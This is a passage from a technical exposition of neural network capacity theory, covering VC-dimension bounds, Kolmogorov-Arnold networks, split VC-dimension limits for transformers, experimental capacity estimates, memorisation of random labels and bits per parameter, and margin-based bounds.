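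The bounds so far are for one architecture that must approximate every function in a family. Yarotsky also proves that some single function is hard to approximate even if we choose the architecture to suit it. Every network with at most $m$ hidden units fits inside one large network with $m$ layers of $m$ units, which has on the order of $m^4$ weights. The bound for families applies to this large network, so for each $\varepsilon$ some function requires at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/(8n)}$ units. Yarotsky then combines such functions into one that requires at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/(9n)}$ units at arbitrarily small errors $\varepsilon$. The proof shows that this function exists but does not give a formula for it.

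### Fewer weights with more digits

The 2 in the exponent of Yarotsky's general bound comes from very deep networks, whose VC-dimension can grow like $W^2$. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) points out that this bound does not rule out deep networks doing much better than classical methods. According to *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (Cheng, Wang and Wang, 2026), very deep ReLU networks need only about $\varepsilon^{-d/(2n)}$ weights, but each weight then needs about $\varepsilon^{-d/(2n)}$ bits, so the total is again about $\varepsilon^{-d/n}$ bits.

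If the activation function gives a network infinite VC-dimension, the argument gives no lower bound on the number of weights. Yarotsky (2021), in *Elementary superexpressive activations*, proves that networks of one fixed size with sine and arcsine units can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy. Cheng and colleagues show that $d+1$ hidden units is the minimum for $d \ge 2$ inputs. In their construction, $d$ units round the coordinates to find the grid cell that contains the input. The last unit uses the cell's number to look up a digit of a single very large stored integer, which gives the function's value in that cell. For functions of bounded slope, this network needs at most on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. A second construction with the same number of units stores the differences between neighbouring cells instead. It needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}$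 bits, the lowest order possible for any way of storing these functions. A special activation function therefore removes the need for many weights but does not reduce the amount of information that must be stored.

### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, each connection has its own adjustable function of one variable, and the units only add their inputs. The standard version uses splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly. "KAN: Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks", which introduced these networks, shows that if the target function can be built by combining smooth one-variable functions in this way, the rate at which error falls with network size need not get worse as $d$ grows. The paper describes this as beating the curse of dimensionality.

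Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, ask whether the credit belongs to the architecture or to the choice of target functions. They first convert the network into an ordinary one. A spline of degree $k$ is a sum of shifted copies of $\max\{0,x\}^k$, so a Kolmogorov-Arnold network with $P$ spline coefficients computes the same function as an ordinary network with that activation function and at most on the order of $P^2$ weights. Yarotsky's bumps then give a lower bound on $P^2$, and taking the square root gives

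$$P \ge c\left(\frac{\varepsilon_0}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d/(4n)}.$$

The constants $c$ and $\varepsilon_0$ do not depend on $d$. For $n = 1$ and an error of $\varepsilon_0/10$, the lower bound grows tenfold with every four additional inputs. These networks therefore suffer from the curse of dimensionality on the full family of smooth functions at any depth.

Ordinary networks can also avoid the curse of dimensionality on suitable targets. Suppose the target combines its $d$ inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, using $d-1$ smooth functions of two variables. An ordinary network with matching connections needs only on the order of $(d-1)\varepsilon^{-2/n}$ units. Ni and colleagues conclude that favourable scaling comes from the target's structure and an architecture that suits it. The theorem does not cover the version common in practice, which adds a smooth non-spline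 function to every connection.

In their experiments, the architecture still mattered when network size was limited. When each component of the target depended on a single input, Kolmogorov-Arnold networks had much lower errors than ordinary networks with the same number of parameters. When the components mixed several inputs, this advantage shrank sharply, and the smallest ordinary networks often did better. On MNIST images with random labels, ReLU networks with up to 500,000 parameters learned all 60,000 labels, while spline networks within the same limit reached only 19.4% training accuracy.

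### Split VC-dimension

The VC-dimension of a single function is 0, so it cannot be used to decide whether a network can perform one particular task. Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025), in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, avoid this problem by treating part of the input as parameters. They choose some of the input positions. Each way of filling those positions gives a function of the remaining positions, and together these functions form a class. The split VC-dimension of the original function is the largest VC-dimension of such a class over all choices of positions.

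For example, let a function of four bits be 1 if exactly one of the pairs $(x_1, x_2)$ and $(x_3, x_4)$ consists of two 1s. Treat $x_2$ and $x_4$ as parameters. The output is $x_2$ when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0$, and it is $x_4$ when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_3 = 1$. We can set $x_2$ and $x_4$ freely, so the class shatters these two inputs. No choice of parameters lets the class shatter three inputs, because three distinct inputs need at least two bits. That leaves at most two bits as parameters, which can produce at most four of the eight labellings.

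Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that if a one-layer softmax transformer computes a function, its size must be at least some fixed power of the function's split VC-dimension. Size here means the largest of three numbers: the length of the list of numbers at each position, the number of heads, and the number of weights in the feedforward part. This lower bound holds even if the transformer calculates with unlimited precision.

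The proof assumes that the transformer gives its answer at a blank token after the input. Each head returns a weighted average to this token, which is one sum over the positions divided by another. Both sums separate into a contribution from the input positions and one from the parameter positions:

$$\frac{A(\text{input}) + B(\text{parameters})}{C(\text{input}) + D(\text{parameters})}.$$

The parameter positions affect the answer only through $B$ and $D$, which are a few numbers per head. We can treat these numbers as the weights of a small network whose inputs are $A$ and $C$. The VC-dimension of this network is at most polynomial in its size, but it must be at least the split VC-dimension of the task.

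### A task for three positions at once

The theorem implies that small one-layer transformers cannot compose functions. The input lists the values of two functions $g$ and $h$ on the numbers from 1 to $n$, followed by a number $x$, and the correct answer is $h(g(x))$. For example, if $g$ gives each singer's year of birth and $h$ gives each year's winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, then $h(g(x))$ is the winner in the year singer $x$ was born.

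We can bound the split VC-dimension from below by fixing $x = 1$ and asking only whether $h(g(1)) = 1$. The input is $g(1)$, any number from 1 to $n$, and the table of $h$ provides the parameters. We can choose for each number whether $h$ sends it to 1, so the class shatters all $n$ inputs and the split VC-dimension is at least $n$. A one-layer transformer for this task must therefore grow in size at least as fast as a power of $n$. Two layers of ordinary attention are enough to avoid this growth.

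Ordinary attention compares positions two at a time, while function composition connects three: the one that holds $x$, the entry for $g(x)$ and the entry for $h(g(x))$. Strassen attention, which Kozachinskiy and colleagues propose, therefore scores pairs of positions. It computes three lists of numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ for every position, and when it updates position $i$, it gives the pair $(j,k)$ the score

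$$a_i \cdot b_j + b_j \cdot c_k + c_k \cdot a_i.$$

For function composition, suitable weights make the score proportional to

$$-(x-j)^2 - (g(j)-m)^2,$$

where $j$ is an entry in the table of $g$ and $m$ is an entry in the table of $h$. The score is highest when $j = x$ and $m = g(x)$, and attention then copies the value $h(g(x))$. The limit for ordinary attention does not apply because each score depends on both members of the pair, so the sums no longer separate into input and parameter parts.

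Scoring every pair for every position would normally take on the order of $n^3$ steps. In Strassen attention, each term of the score involves only two positions, so a computer can sum over all pairs by multiplying $n \times n$ matrices, which takes on the order of $n^{2.372}$ steps with the fastest method the paper cites. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also trained one-layer models on function composition and three similar tasks. Only Strassen attention and an older mechanism that takes $n^3$ steps reached high accuracy on all four.

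### Softmax transformers of any fixed depth

With more layers, the sums no longer separate as cleanly. Dooley and colleagues instead use their bound of order $n^4$ on the VC-dimension of softmax transformers to find limits that hold at any fixed depth.

One of these limits concerns functions that ignore the order of their input and depend only on how often each symbol occurs. To count the possible inputs to such a function, write the $n$ symbols in alphabetical order and put a divider between each symbol and the next. With six symbols there are five dividers, so the number of possible combinations of counts is the number of ways to place five dividers among $n+5$ places:

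$$\binom{n+5}{5} = \frac{(n+5)(n+4)(n+3)(n+2)(n+1)}{120}.$$

As with strings of bits, the class of all order-independent functions shatters a set with one string for each combination of symbol counts. The VC-dimension of this class therefore grows like $n^5$, while the transformer's grows at most like $n^4$, so for long enough inputs the transformer cannot compute some of these functions. With five symbols, the number of combinations grows only like $n^4$, so the bound does not rule out that the transformer can compute every order-independent function.

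If the constant in the $n^4$ bound were 1, the count would first exceed the bound at 105 symbols. The real constant depends on the architecture, so the theorem does not give the length at which a particular transformer fails. It also doesn't identify a function that the transformer cannot compute, and there may be no computer program that can compute that function either. However, a transformer with exact real weights can compute some functions that no program can. The proof also doesn't show that the transformer would make many mistakes, because one wrongly labeled combination of counts is enough for it to fail.

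Dooley and colleagues also prove a limit on reading the digits of a number. A transformer receives a real number between 0 and 1 as part of an input of length $n$, and has to output the number's $b$th binary digit. As the number increases from 0 to 1, this digit is 1 on $2^{b-1}$ separate intervals. With the rest of the input fixed, the numbers for which a transformer outputs 1 form at most $2^{Cn^4}$ separate pieces, where $C$ depends on the transformer. It therefore cannot read digits much beyond the $n^4$-th on long inputs, even if $b$ is known in advance. This proof counts the pieces directly, without using VC-dimension.

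Here the task is explicit, but its input is a real number with unlimited digits. Split VC-dimension cannot yet give a similar result for a task with a fixed alphabet, because Dooley and colleagues' upper bound for trained transformers is of order $n^6$, while the split VC-dimension of any such task is at most proportional to $n$. They also explain that proving a strong enough limit for an explicit task of this kind would solve a long-standing problem about the size of logical circuits.

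### Small solutions and what training finds

A proof that a network can represent a function does not show that training will find suitable weights. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with four functions. Earlier researchers had trained both Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and ordinary networks on these functions, and the ordinary ones did worse. Ni and colleagues built accurate Kolmogorov-Arnold networks for the functions by hand and converted them into ordinary networks, which had essentially the same errors but more parameters. The ordinary networks in the earlier comparison may therefore have done worse because of their training or size.

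*Indexing* (Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia, 2026) compares theory with training on a simpler task, where the input is $n$ bits and a number $i$, and the correct answer is the $i$th bit. If $i$ comes last, a small one-layer softmax transformer can look up the bit. A recurrent network has to summarise all the bits before it receives $i$. The summary acts as a set of parameters that must be able to produce every labelling of the $n$ possible values of $i$, so VC-dimension rules out a small recurrent network with any fixed number of layers. The same holds for state-space models such as Mamba, which update their summary by a linear rule. If $i$ comes first, a small one-layer recurrent network can use it to pick out the right bit when that bit arrives, while transformers and state-space models need two layers.

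The table shows how many training runs reached perfect accuracy on 2,000 test examples.

| Number of bits | Small solution exists for every $n$ | Theory rules out small solutions for large $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 of 40 | 70 of 75 |
| 16 | 40 of 40 | 51 of 75 |
| 32 | 40 of 40 | 13 of 75 |
| 64 | 38 of 40 | 0 of 75 |

The results follow the theory closely, but the theorems do not give the length at which a network of a given size must fail. The paper warns that "training failure is not evidence of impossibility", and the networks that failed at 64 bits might have had suitable weights that training did not find.

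These limits also assume that the model answers immediately. A transformer allowed to write as many intermediate tokens as it needs can in principle carry out any computation, so a task that is impossible in one pass may be possible in several.

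## Measuring the capacity of a network by experiment

The VC-dimension of the example ReLU network is between 51,744 and about 1.68 million, and for many architectures the known range is even wider. Researchers have therefore tried to measure capacity by training networks and checking what they can fit.

A class shatters a set of inputs exactly when a perfect training method reaches zero training error on every labelling of the set. Mouhajir and Nechba (2023), in *Computing the Vapnik Chervonenkis Dimension for Non-Discrete Settings*, base an approximate method on this link between training and shattering. Trying every labelling is feasible only for very small sets, since 20 inputs have about a million labellings and 50 inputs have about $10^{15}$.

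### Fitting a curve to the errors on two halves

*Measuring the VC-Dimension of a Learning Machine* (Vapnik, Levin and LeCun, 1994) proposed a method that needs far fewer training runs. It uses two samples of $n$ examples each. If the class is flexible compared with $n$, it contains a function that does well on one sample and badly on the other. As $n$ grows, the largest possible difference between the two error rates shrinks at a speed that depends on the VC-dimension $d$.

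McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds*, set out the procedure in steps:

1. Draw $2n$ inputs, label them at random and divide them into two halves.
2. Reverse all the labels in the second half.
3. Train the classifier on all $2n$ examples together.
4. Restore the original labels and compute the difference between the error rates on the two halves.
5. Repeat this $m$ times with new data and average the differences.
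6. Do the same for several values of $n$, and find the $d$ for which a theoretical curve fits the averages best.

Reversing the labels turns the search for the largest difference into ordinary training. A mistake on a reversed label is a correct answer on the original one. If the classifier gets a share $e$ of the combined examples wrong, the difference between the halves is $1-2e$, so the fewer mistakes it makes in step 3, the larger the difference.

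The curve equals 1 for $n$ below $d/2$, since a class can fit a shattered set of up to $d$ inputs in every way. For larger $n$ it is

$$\Phi(n) = 0.16\,\frac{\ln\frac{2n}{d}+1}{\frac{n}{d}-0.149}\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{1.2\left(\frac{n}{d}-0.149\right)}{\ln\frac{2n}{d}+1}}\right).$$

Its general shape comes from VC theory. Vapnik and colleagues chose the constants 0.16 and 1.2 numerically, and 0.149 makes the curve start at 1. It depends only on the ratio $n/d$:

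| $n/d$ | Expected difference | Mistakes on the combined examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.13 | 43% |

Suppose the average difference is 0.49 for $n = 100$. Then $n/d$ is about 2, and the estimated VC-dimension is 50.

Vapnik and colleagues tested the method on several types of linear classifier, whose VC-dimension is known to be one more than the number of measurements per input. McDonald and colleagues report that the method recovered this value regardless of how the data were generated.

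The estimate is sensitive to noise. If the average in the example came out at 0.54 instead of 0.49, the estimate would be 59 instead of 50. McDonald and colleagues prove that the error shrinks like one over the square root of the total number of training runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. The constants in their theorem are too large for planning an experiment. The theorem requires more than 100 million runs to guarantee, with 95% probability, an estimate within 10 of a true value of 100. It also assumes that the average difference lies exactly on the curve.

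The choice of sample sizes also matters, because the curve is flat for $n$ below $d/2$ and measurements there are nearly useless. The original method spaced the sample sizes evenly and repeated each measurement equally often. *Measuring the VC-Dimension Using Optimized Experimental Design* (Shao, Cherkassky and Li, 2000) instead uses unevenly spaced sample sizes and repeats some measurements more than others. In the paper's simulations, this gave more accurate estimates of the VC-dimension, and choosing between models with these estimates led to better predictions.

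The method still did not catch on. Mpoudeu and Clarke (2018), in *Model Selection via the VC Dimension*, suggest that it was too unstable because the theoretical curve did not follow the true differences closely enough. They derived a different curve for regression, where the output is a number, and added another round of resampling to steady the estimate. In their tests, the revised method chose between regression models about as well as standard methods such as cross-validation.

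### Why the estimate depends on the training method

The VC-dimension is a property of the function class, but the experiment measures the class and the training method together. For example, half-spaces with a large number $W$ of weights can produce nearly every labelling of $1.9W$ points in general position, by Cover's count. A perfect training method would therefore reach a difference close to 1 at $n = 0.95W$, and the curve would give a VC-dimension of at least $1.9W$, almost twice the true value.

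Least squares, a quick and common way to fit a linear classifier, makes more mistakes. For normally distributed inputs, it reaches a difference of only about 0.71 at the same sample size, which corresponds to an estimate of about $0.92W$. Least squares gives the better estimate despite being less accurate, because the constants in the curve happen to suit it. They might not suit another class or training method.

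People often call a VC-dimension measured by experiment an "effective" VC-dimension. Bottou, Cortes and Vapnik (1994), in *On the Effective VC Dimension*, point out that this idea assumes a real learning curve has the same algebraic form as the VC bound, only with a smaller $d$. They thought this assumption needed serious discussion, since the bound greatly overestimates the test error. They proposed instead a measure of capacity that explicitly depends on the data and the training algorithm. It bounds the difference between the errors on a training set and on one particular test set, which allows a much tighter result.

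An effective VC-dimension can help predict how a given training method behaves, but putting it into the VC bound does not give a guarantee. The bound requires the VC-dimension of the whole class, which an experiment can underestimate if the training method misses some labellings that the class can produce.

No established measurement of this kind appears to exist for a modern deep network. In *A Capacity Scaling Law for Artificial Neural Networks*, Friedland and Krell (2017) report that Vapnik and colleagues themselves excluded neural networks from the method as "beyond theory". Later experiments have mostly addressed the simpler question of how many random labels a network can learn.

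### Networks that learn random labels

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on the correct labels, and then trained the same architectures on labels drawn at random (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, 2016). They used the standard photograph collections CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in 10 categories, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000.

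The CIFAR-10 experiments used small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two fully connected networks with 512 units per hidden layer. The ImageNet experiments used the larger Inception V3. The table shows accuracies for networks trained without any technique meant to prevent overfitting.

| Network | Weights | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels |
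|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% |
| Inception V3 on ImageNet | – | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% |

After training on random labels, the networks did no better on new images than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues did not adjust the training settings for the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The small Inception network also fitted the training set perfectly when they replaced the images with random noise. When they randomised only some of the labels, the network still fitted every label in the training set, and its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

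Zhang and colleagues then tested whether regularisation, a set of techniques that discourage overfitting, could explain the good test results on true labels. They tried weight decay, which keeps the weights small; dropout, which switches off random units during training; and data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images. On ImageNet, all three together raised test accuracy from 59.80% to 77.84%, and data augmentation alone raised it to 72.95%. On CIFAR-10, data augmentation and weight decay raised the small Inception network's accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%.

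Regularisation improved test accuracy, but the networks predicted far better than chance without it. It also did little to stop them from learning random labels. With weight decay, three of the four CIFAR-10 networks still fitted at least 99% of the random labels, while the fourth, AlexNet, failed to learn. Inception V3 fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels with both dropout and weight decay. On CIFAR-10, the choice of architecture affected test accuracy much more than regularisation did.

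### From one fitted labelling to a lower bound

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the capacity of these networks is "large enough to shatter the training data", and Friedland and Krell take the experiment to show that the VC-dimension exceeds the size of the data set. Neither conclusion follows, because the networks fitted only a few labellings of the data, and shattering requires fitting every possible labelling.

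However, the labels were random, so even one success is informative. We turn the ten categories into a yes/no question by asking whether the network's answer is one of the first five. A random category then becomes a fair coin toss for each image. If the class could produce fewer than 5% of all yes/no labellings of these images, a random labelling would have less than a 5% chance of being one of them. One perfect fit is therefore good evidence that the class can produce at least 5% of the labellings.

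By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, a class with a small VC-dimension cannot produce so many. If it can produce at least half of all labellings of $n$ inputs, then

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i} \ge 2^{n-1}.$$

The left-hand side counts the subsets with at most $d$ members, and it reaches half of all $2^n$ subsets only when $d$ is about $n/2$. For 50,000 images, the VC-dimension is then at least 25,000. Lowering the share from half to 5% only reduces this bound to about 24,800, because nearly all subsets of a large set contain close to half of its members.

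A similar counting argument applies when a network fits the labels imperfectly. Inception V3 got 4.8% of its random labels wrong. Each function in the class can match only a limited number of labellings to within 4.8% error, so the class must still produce an enormous number of different labellings. This gives a VC-dimension of at least about a fifth of the number of images, or roughly 256,000.

These lower bounds are enough to make the usual guarantees vacuous. With $d = n/2$, the VC bound on the generalisation gap is about 3.1, or about 1.3 with better constants, but the gap can never exceed 1. Even if the VC-dimension of the small Inception network were only 25,000, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points with the VC bound would take about 215 million training images.

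Better constants could not make a bound that ignores the labels tight for true labels. On CIFAR-10, the same class on the same images has a gap between training and test error of about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones, so the bound must be at least about 90 points in both cases. Zhang and colleagues also make this argument about Rademacher complexity, which is close to its maximum for any class that can fit nearly all random labels.

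### Fitting any labels with 2n + d weights

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n + d$ weights can produce any labelling of any $n$ distinct inputs, where $d$ is now the number of measurements per input. The network computes

$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max\{0,\ a \cdot x - b_j\}.$$

All $n$ hidden units share the same list $a$ of $d$ input weights, and each has its own $b_j$ and output weight $w_j$.

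We first choose $a$ so that $a \cdot x$ differs for every input, which places the inputs at different points on a line. We then put one cut-off $b_j$ just before each input. The first input activates only the first hidden unit, the second activates the first two, and so on. We can therefore set the output weights one at a time, since each new weight affects only the current input and later ones.

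Suppose three inputs land at 1, 2 and 3, the cut-offs are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the desired outputs are 1, 0 and 1. The first input gives $0.5w_1 = 1$, so $w_1 = 2$. The second gives $1.5 \times 2 + 0.5w_2 = 0$, so $w_2 = -6$. The third gives $2.5 \times 2 - 1.5 \times 6 + 0.5w_3 = 1$, so $w_3 = 10$.

The construction needs 102,352 weights for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours. That is less than a tenth of the number in any network Zhang and colleagues trained. But the construction also needs a hidden unit for every image, so it does not apply to their networks with 512 units per layer. A second version with $k$ layers has width of order $n/k$ and still uses on the order of $n + d$ weights.

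The theorem guarantees that the network shatters every set of $n$ distinct inputs, which is stronger than a VC-dimension of at least $n$, since that requires shattering only one such set. By Sontag's result, shattering every set with standard activation functions requires the number of weights to grow at least as fast as $n$.

### Bits per parameter in language models

Researchers now measure the capacity of language models in bits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries $\log_2 2{,}048 = 11$ bits, so a sequence carries 704. Since the sequences have no pattern, a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them.

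A trained model assigns a probability $p$ to each sequence, and a standard compression method can store the sequence in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. If a model reduces this number from 704 to 100, it has memorised 604 bits of the sequence. Morris and colleagues added up the savings over the whole training set and repeated the experiment with larger and larger sets. The total rose and then levelled off, and they took its highest value as the model's capacity.

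The models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter, and their capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The largest model reported, with eight layers and 6.86 million parameters, stored about 25 million bits, or about 35,700 complete sequences. Depth brought no clear advantage. Averaged over models of different widths, capacity was 3.5 bits per parameter with one layer, 3.8 with two, 3.5 with four and 3.3 with eight.

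Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 only raised the average from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. This suggests that ordinary training does not use the extra digits the way bit extraction does.

Estimates from other experiments differ, partly because the experiments use different tasks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier work as giving 2 to 4 bits per parameter, with the lower figure coming from models trained on invented biographies. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and other transformers, and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. Capacity again grew almost linearly with the number of parameters, so the proportionality looks more reliable than any estimate of the constant.

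Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier experimenters trained their models too briefly and tuned their settings too little. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, and searched for the narrowest model that learned every fact. As the number of facts increased from 45 to 49,920, the required width grew only like the logarithm of that number. The number of weights outside the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each subject, relation and object, therefore grew like the square of that logarithm.

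The transformer's embedding table is also trained, and in these experiments it gained rows as the number of facts grew. At a fixed precision, the other weights are too few to hold the information in a very large collection of random facts, so the table must hold most of it. The result is compatible with capacity that grows in proportion to the total number of weights, so it does not mean that a transformer can store exponentially many facts per weight.

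### How stored bits relate to VC-dimension

If a class shatters $d$ inputs, its weights can store $d$ bits, one for each label. More generally, a class that can produce $2^C$ different labellings of $N$ inputs can store $C$ bits about them. The Sauer-Shelah lemma then gives, for $N \ge d$,

$$C \le d\log_2\frac{eN}{d}.$$

The number of random labels a network can store may be larger or smaller than its VC-dimension. Half-spaces have a VC-dimension of one per weight, but by Cover's count they can store about two random labels per weight on typical inputs. A bit-extraction network may shatter a specially built set that is much larger than the number of random labels it could learn through training.

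The measurement by Morris and colleagues also differs from VC-dimension in what it counts. Their models assign probabilities to 2,048 tokens, and any increase in the probability of the right token counts, even if that probability stays below one half. VC-dimension applies to yes/no labels and counts only exact fits. A capacity of 25 million bits is therefore not an estimate of the VC-dimension, although neither can exceed the total number of bits in the weights.

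Friedland and Krell tried to connect the two more closely. They define one capacity as the largest number of randomly placed points for which a network can produce every labelling, and a second as the largest number for which it can produce at least half of the labellings. They claim that both grow at most in proportion to the number of weights. This claim agrees with Cover's count for a single threshold unit, but it cannot hold for ReLU networks in general, because Vardi and colleagues' networks fit any $N$ well-separated points with about $\sqrt{N}$ weights. Friedland and Krell treat the size of a weight as irrelevant in their proof, so they overlook the labels that its digits can store.

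### Failed training, too few runs and unsuitable inputs

An optimiser may fail to find a labelling that the class contains, which makes the capacity look too small. For example, AlexNet could not learn random labels with weight decay, but weight decay only changes how training chooses the weights, not the architecture's VC-dimension. For language models, measured capacity depends heavily on the length of training. Basareh and colleagues cite experiments in which models stored one bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times and two bits after 1,000 times. In their own experiments, they allowed up to 40,000 exposures.

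Short training can also distort comparisons between models. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) finds that larger transformers memorise a sequence after fewer repetitions. After the same number of repetitions, a small model may therefore be further from its limit than a large one.

An experiment can measure zero capacity even when the network has learned something. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures the capacity of adapters, small sets of extra weights that engineers train while leaving the original language model unchanged. For one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the measured capacity on the largest data set was zero. Training had reduced the code length of unseen random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840, so the adapter had learned something about random tokens in general. But the formula counts only code lengths below 704 bits, and no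 training sequence's code length fell that low.

The share of achievable labellings is uncertain after only a few repetitions. One success with a random labelling supports a share of at least 5% at the 95% confidence level, and it takes five successes out of five to support a share of at least half. The difference between these two shares has little effect on the lower bound on VC-dimension when $n$ is large. Failures are harder to interpret, because the network might fit the same labelling from another random start or with other training settings.

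Real inputs may be much harder to separate than the best-placed set, which can make the VC-dimension look too small. In an extreme case, if all the inputs lie on one line, half-spaces in 784 dimensions can shatter at most two of them, although the VC-dimension of these half-spaces is 785. Zhang and colleagues found that networks began to fit random labels sooner on noise images than on photographs, perhaps because photographs of the same category are more alike. Typical inputs can also make the VC-dimension look too large, if an experimenter mistakes success on most labellings for success on all of them.

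Using the correct labels instead of random ones would inflate the result further. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024) finds that networks can fit many more examples with correct labels than with random ones, and that the size of this difference predicts how well a network does on new examples.

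## Explaining good predictions from oversized networks by small weights and margins

The small Inception network recognises about 86% of new images, although it has far more weights than training examples and the VC bound for its class is vacuous. van Erven (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 7*, notes that in theory we need far more examples than weights, but in practice we often have far fewer. Wang and Scott (2021), in *VC dimension of partially quantized neural networks in the overparametrized regime*, point to a similar puzzle in AdaBoost, which takes a weighted vote among many simple classifiers. Its test error can keep falling while its VC-dimension grows with every round of training.

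VC theory might still explain why an oversized network predicts well if training only returns functions from a part of the class with much lower capacity, since a bound for that part may be small. Training usually starts from small weights and often includes weight decay, so the functions with small weights are a natural candidate for that part. For linear classifiers, small weights correspond to large margins.

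### Why a large margin limits shattering

Suppose all inputs have $N$ features and lie in a ball of radius $R$ around the origin. We ask how many points half-spaces can shatter if, for every labelling, each point must be on the correct side of the boundary and at least a distance $\gamma$ from it.

Take $m$ such points and first let the boundary pass through the origin. Write the labels as $y_i = \pm 1$. For each labelling there is a vector $w$ of length 1 with $y_i\,w\cdot x_i \ge \gamma$ for every $i$. Adding up these $m$ inequalities gives

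$$m\gamma \;\le\; w\cdot\sum_i y_i x_i \;\le\; \Bigl\|\sum_i y_i x_i\Bigr\|.$$

We now choose the labels by tossing coins. When we square the right-hand side, the terms that involve two different points average to zero, so the average of the square is $\sum_i \|x_i\|^2$, which is at most $mR^2$. For at least one labelling, the square is no larger than this average, so $m^2\gamma^2 \le mR^2$ and therefore $m \le R^2/\gamma^2$.

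The number of features has dropped out. If the boundary can lie anywhere, a similar argument with labellings split as evenly as possible allows one more point. Half-spaces without a margin shatter at most $N+1$ points, so in either case the largest number $d$ satisfies

$$d \le \min\left(\frac{R^2}{\gamma^2},\,N\right) + 1.$$

Strictly, we have to round $R^2/\gamma^2$ up to a whole number. The corners of an equilateral triangle in a circle of radius 1 can be separated in every way with a margin of 0.75, although $R^2/\gamma^2$ is only 1.78.

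With 10,000 features, $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the limit is 101 points instead of 10,001. The limit stays at 101 even with infinitely many features. This matters for support vector machines, which compute many features from each input and look for the linear boundary with the largest margin. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) explains that these machines can have infinite VC-dimension.

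We can connect margins with weights by rescaling $w$ and $b$ so that $w\cdot x+b$ is $1$ or $-1$ at the training examples closest to the boundary. The margin $\gamma$ is then $1/\|w\|$, where the norm $\|w\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so $R^2/\gamma^2$ equals $R^2\|w\|^2$.

A limit on the norm of the weights alone leaves the VC-dimension of half-spaces at $N+1$, because dividing $w$ and $b$ by 1,000 changes no label. The margin bound counts only labellings that keep every point away from the boundary. One can make this precise by leaving a classifier's label undefined within $\gamma$ of its boundary, and counting a set as shattered only if the classifiers that produce its labellings are defined on all of it. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026) uses such partial functions.

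Mount (2015), in *How sure are you that large margin implies low VC dimension?*, examines the usual two-step argument that a large margin implies a low VC-dimension, which in turn implies a low test error. Mount notes that VC-dimension serves only to connect margins to test error, so a theorem that connects them directly makes it unnecessary.

### Fat-shattering dimension

Such theorems use the fat-shattering dimension, which applies to functions with real-valued outputs. A class fat-shatters the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ at scale $\gamma$ if we can fix levels $r_1,\dots,r_m$ such that, for every yes/no labelling, some function $f$ in the class satisfies

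$$f(x_i) \ge r_i + \gamma \ \text{ where the label is 1,}\qquad f(x_i) \le r_i - \gamma\ \text{ where it is 0.}$$

The fat-shattering dimension at scale $\gamma$, written $\text{fat}(\gamma)$, is the size of the largest such set. For example, the class of all functions with values between $-0.01$ and $0.01$ has infinite VC-dimension if we classify by the sign of the output, but its fat-shattering dimension at scale 0.1 is zero because no two of its functions differ by as much as 0.2. For linear functions $w \cdot x$ with $\|w\| \le 1$, the coin-tossing argument gives $\text{fat}(\gamma) \le R^2/\gamma^2$.

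In 1996 Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, used this dimension to bound the test error of classifiers that give the label 1 when their output is positive. Fix $\gamma$ in advance and let $D = \text{fat}(\gamma/16)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class satisfies

$$\text{test error} \le s_\gamma + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left(D\ln\frac{50en}{D}\,\log_2(1250n) + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)},$$

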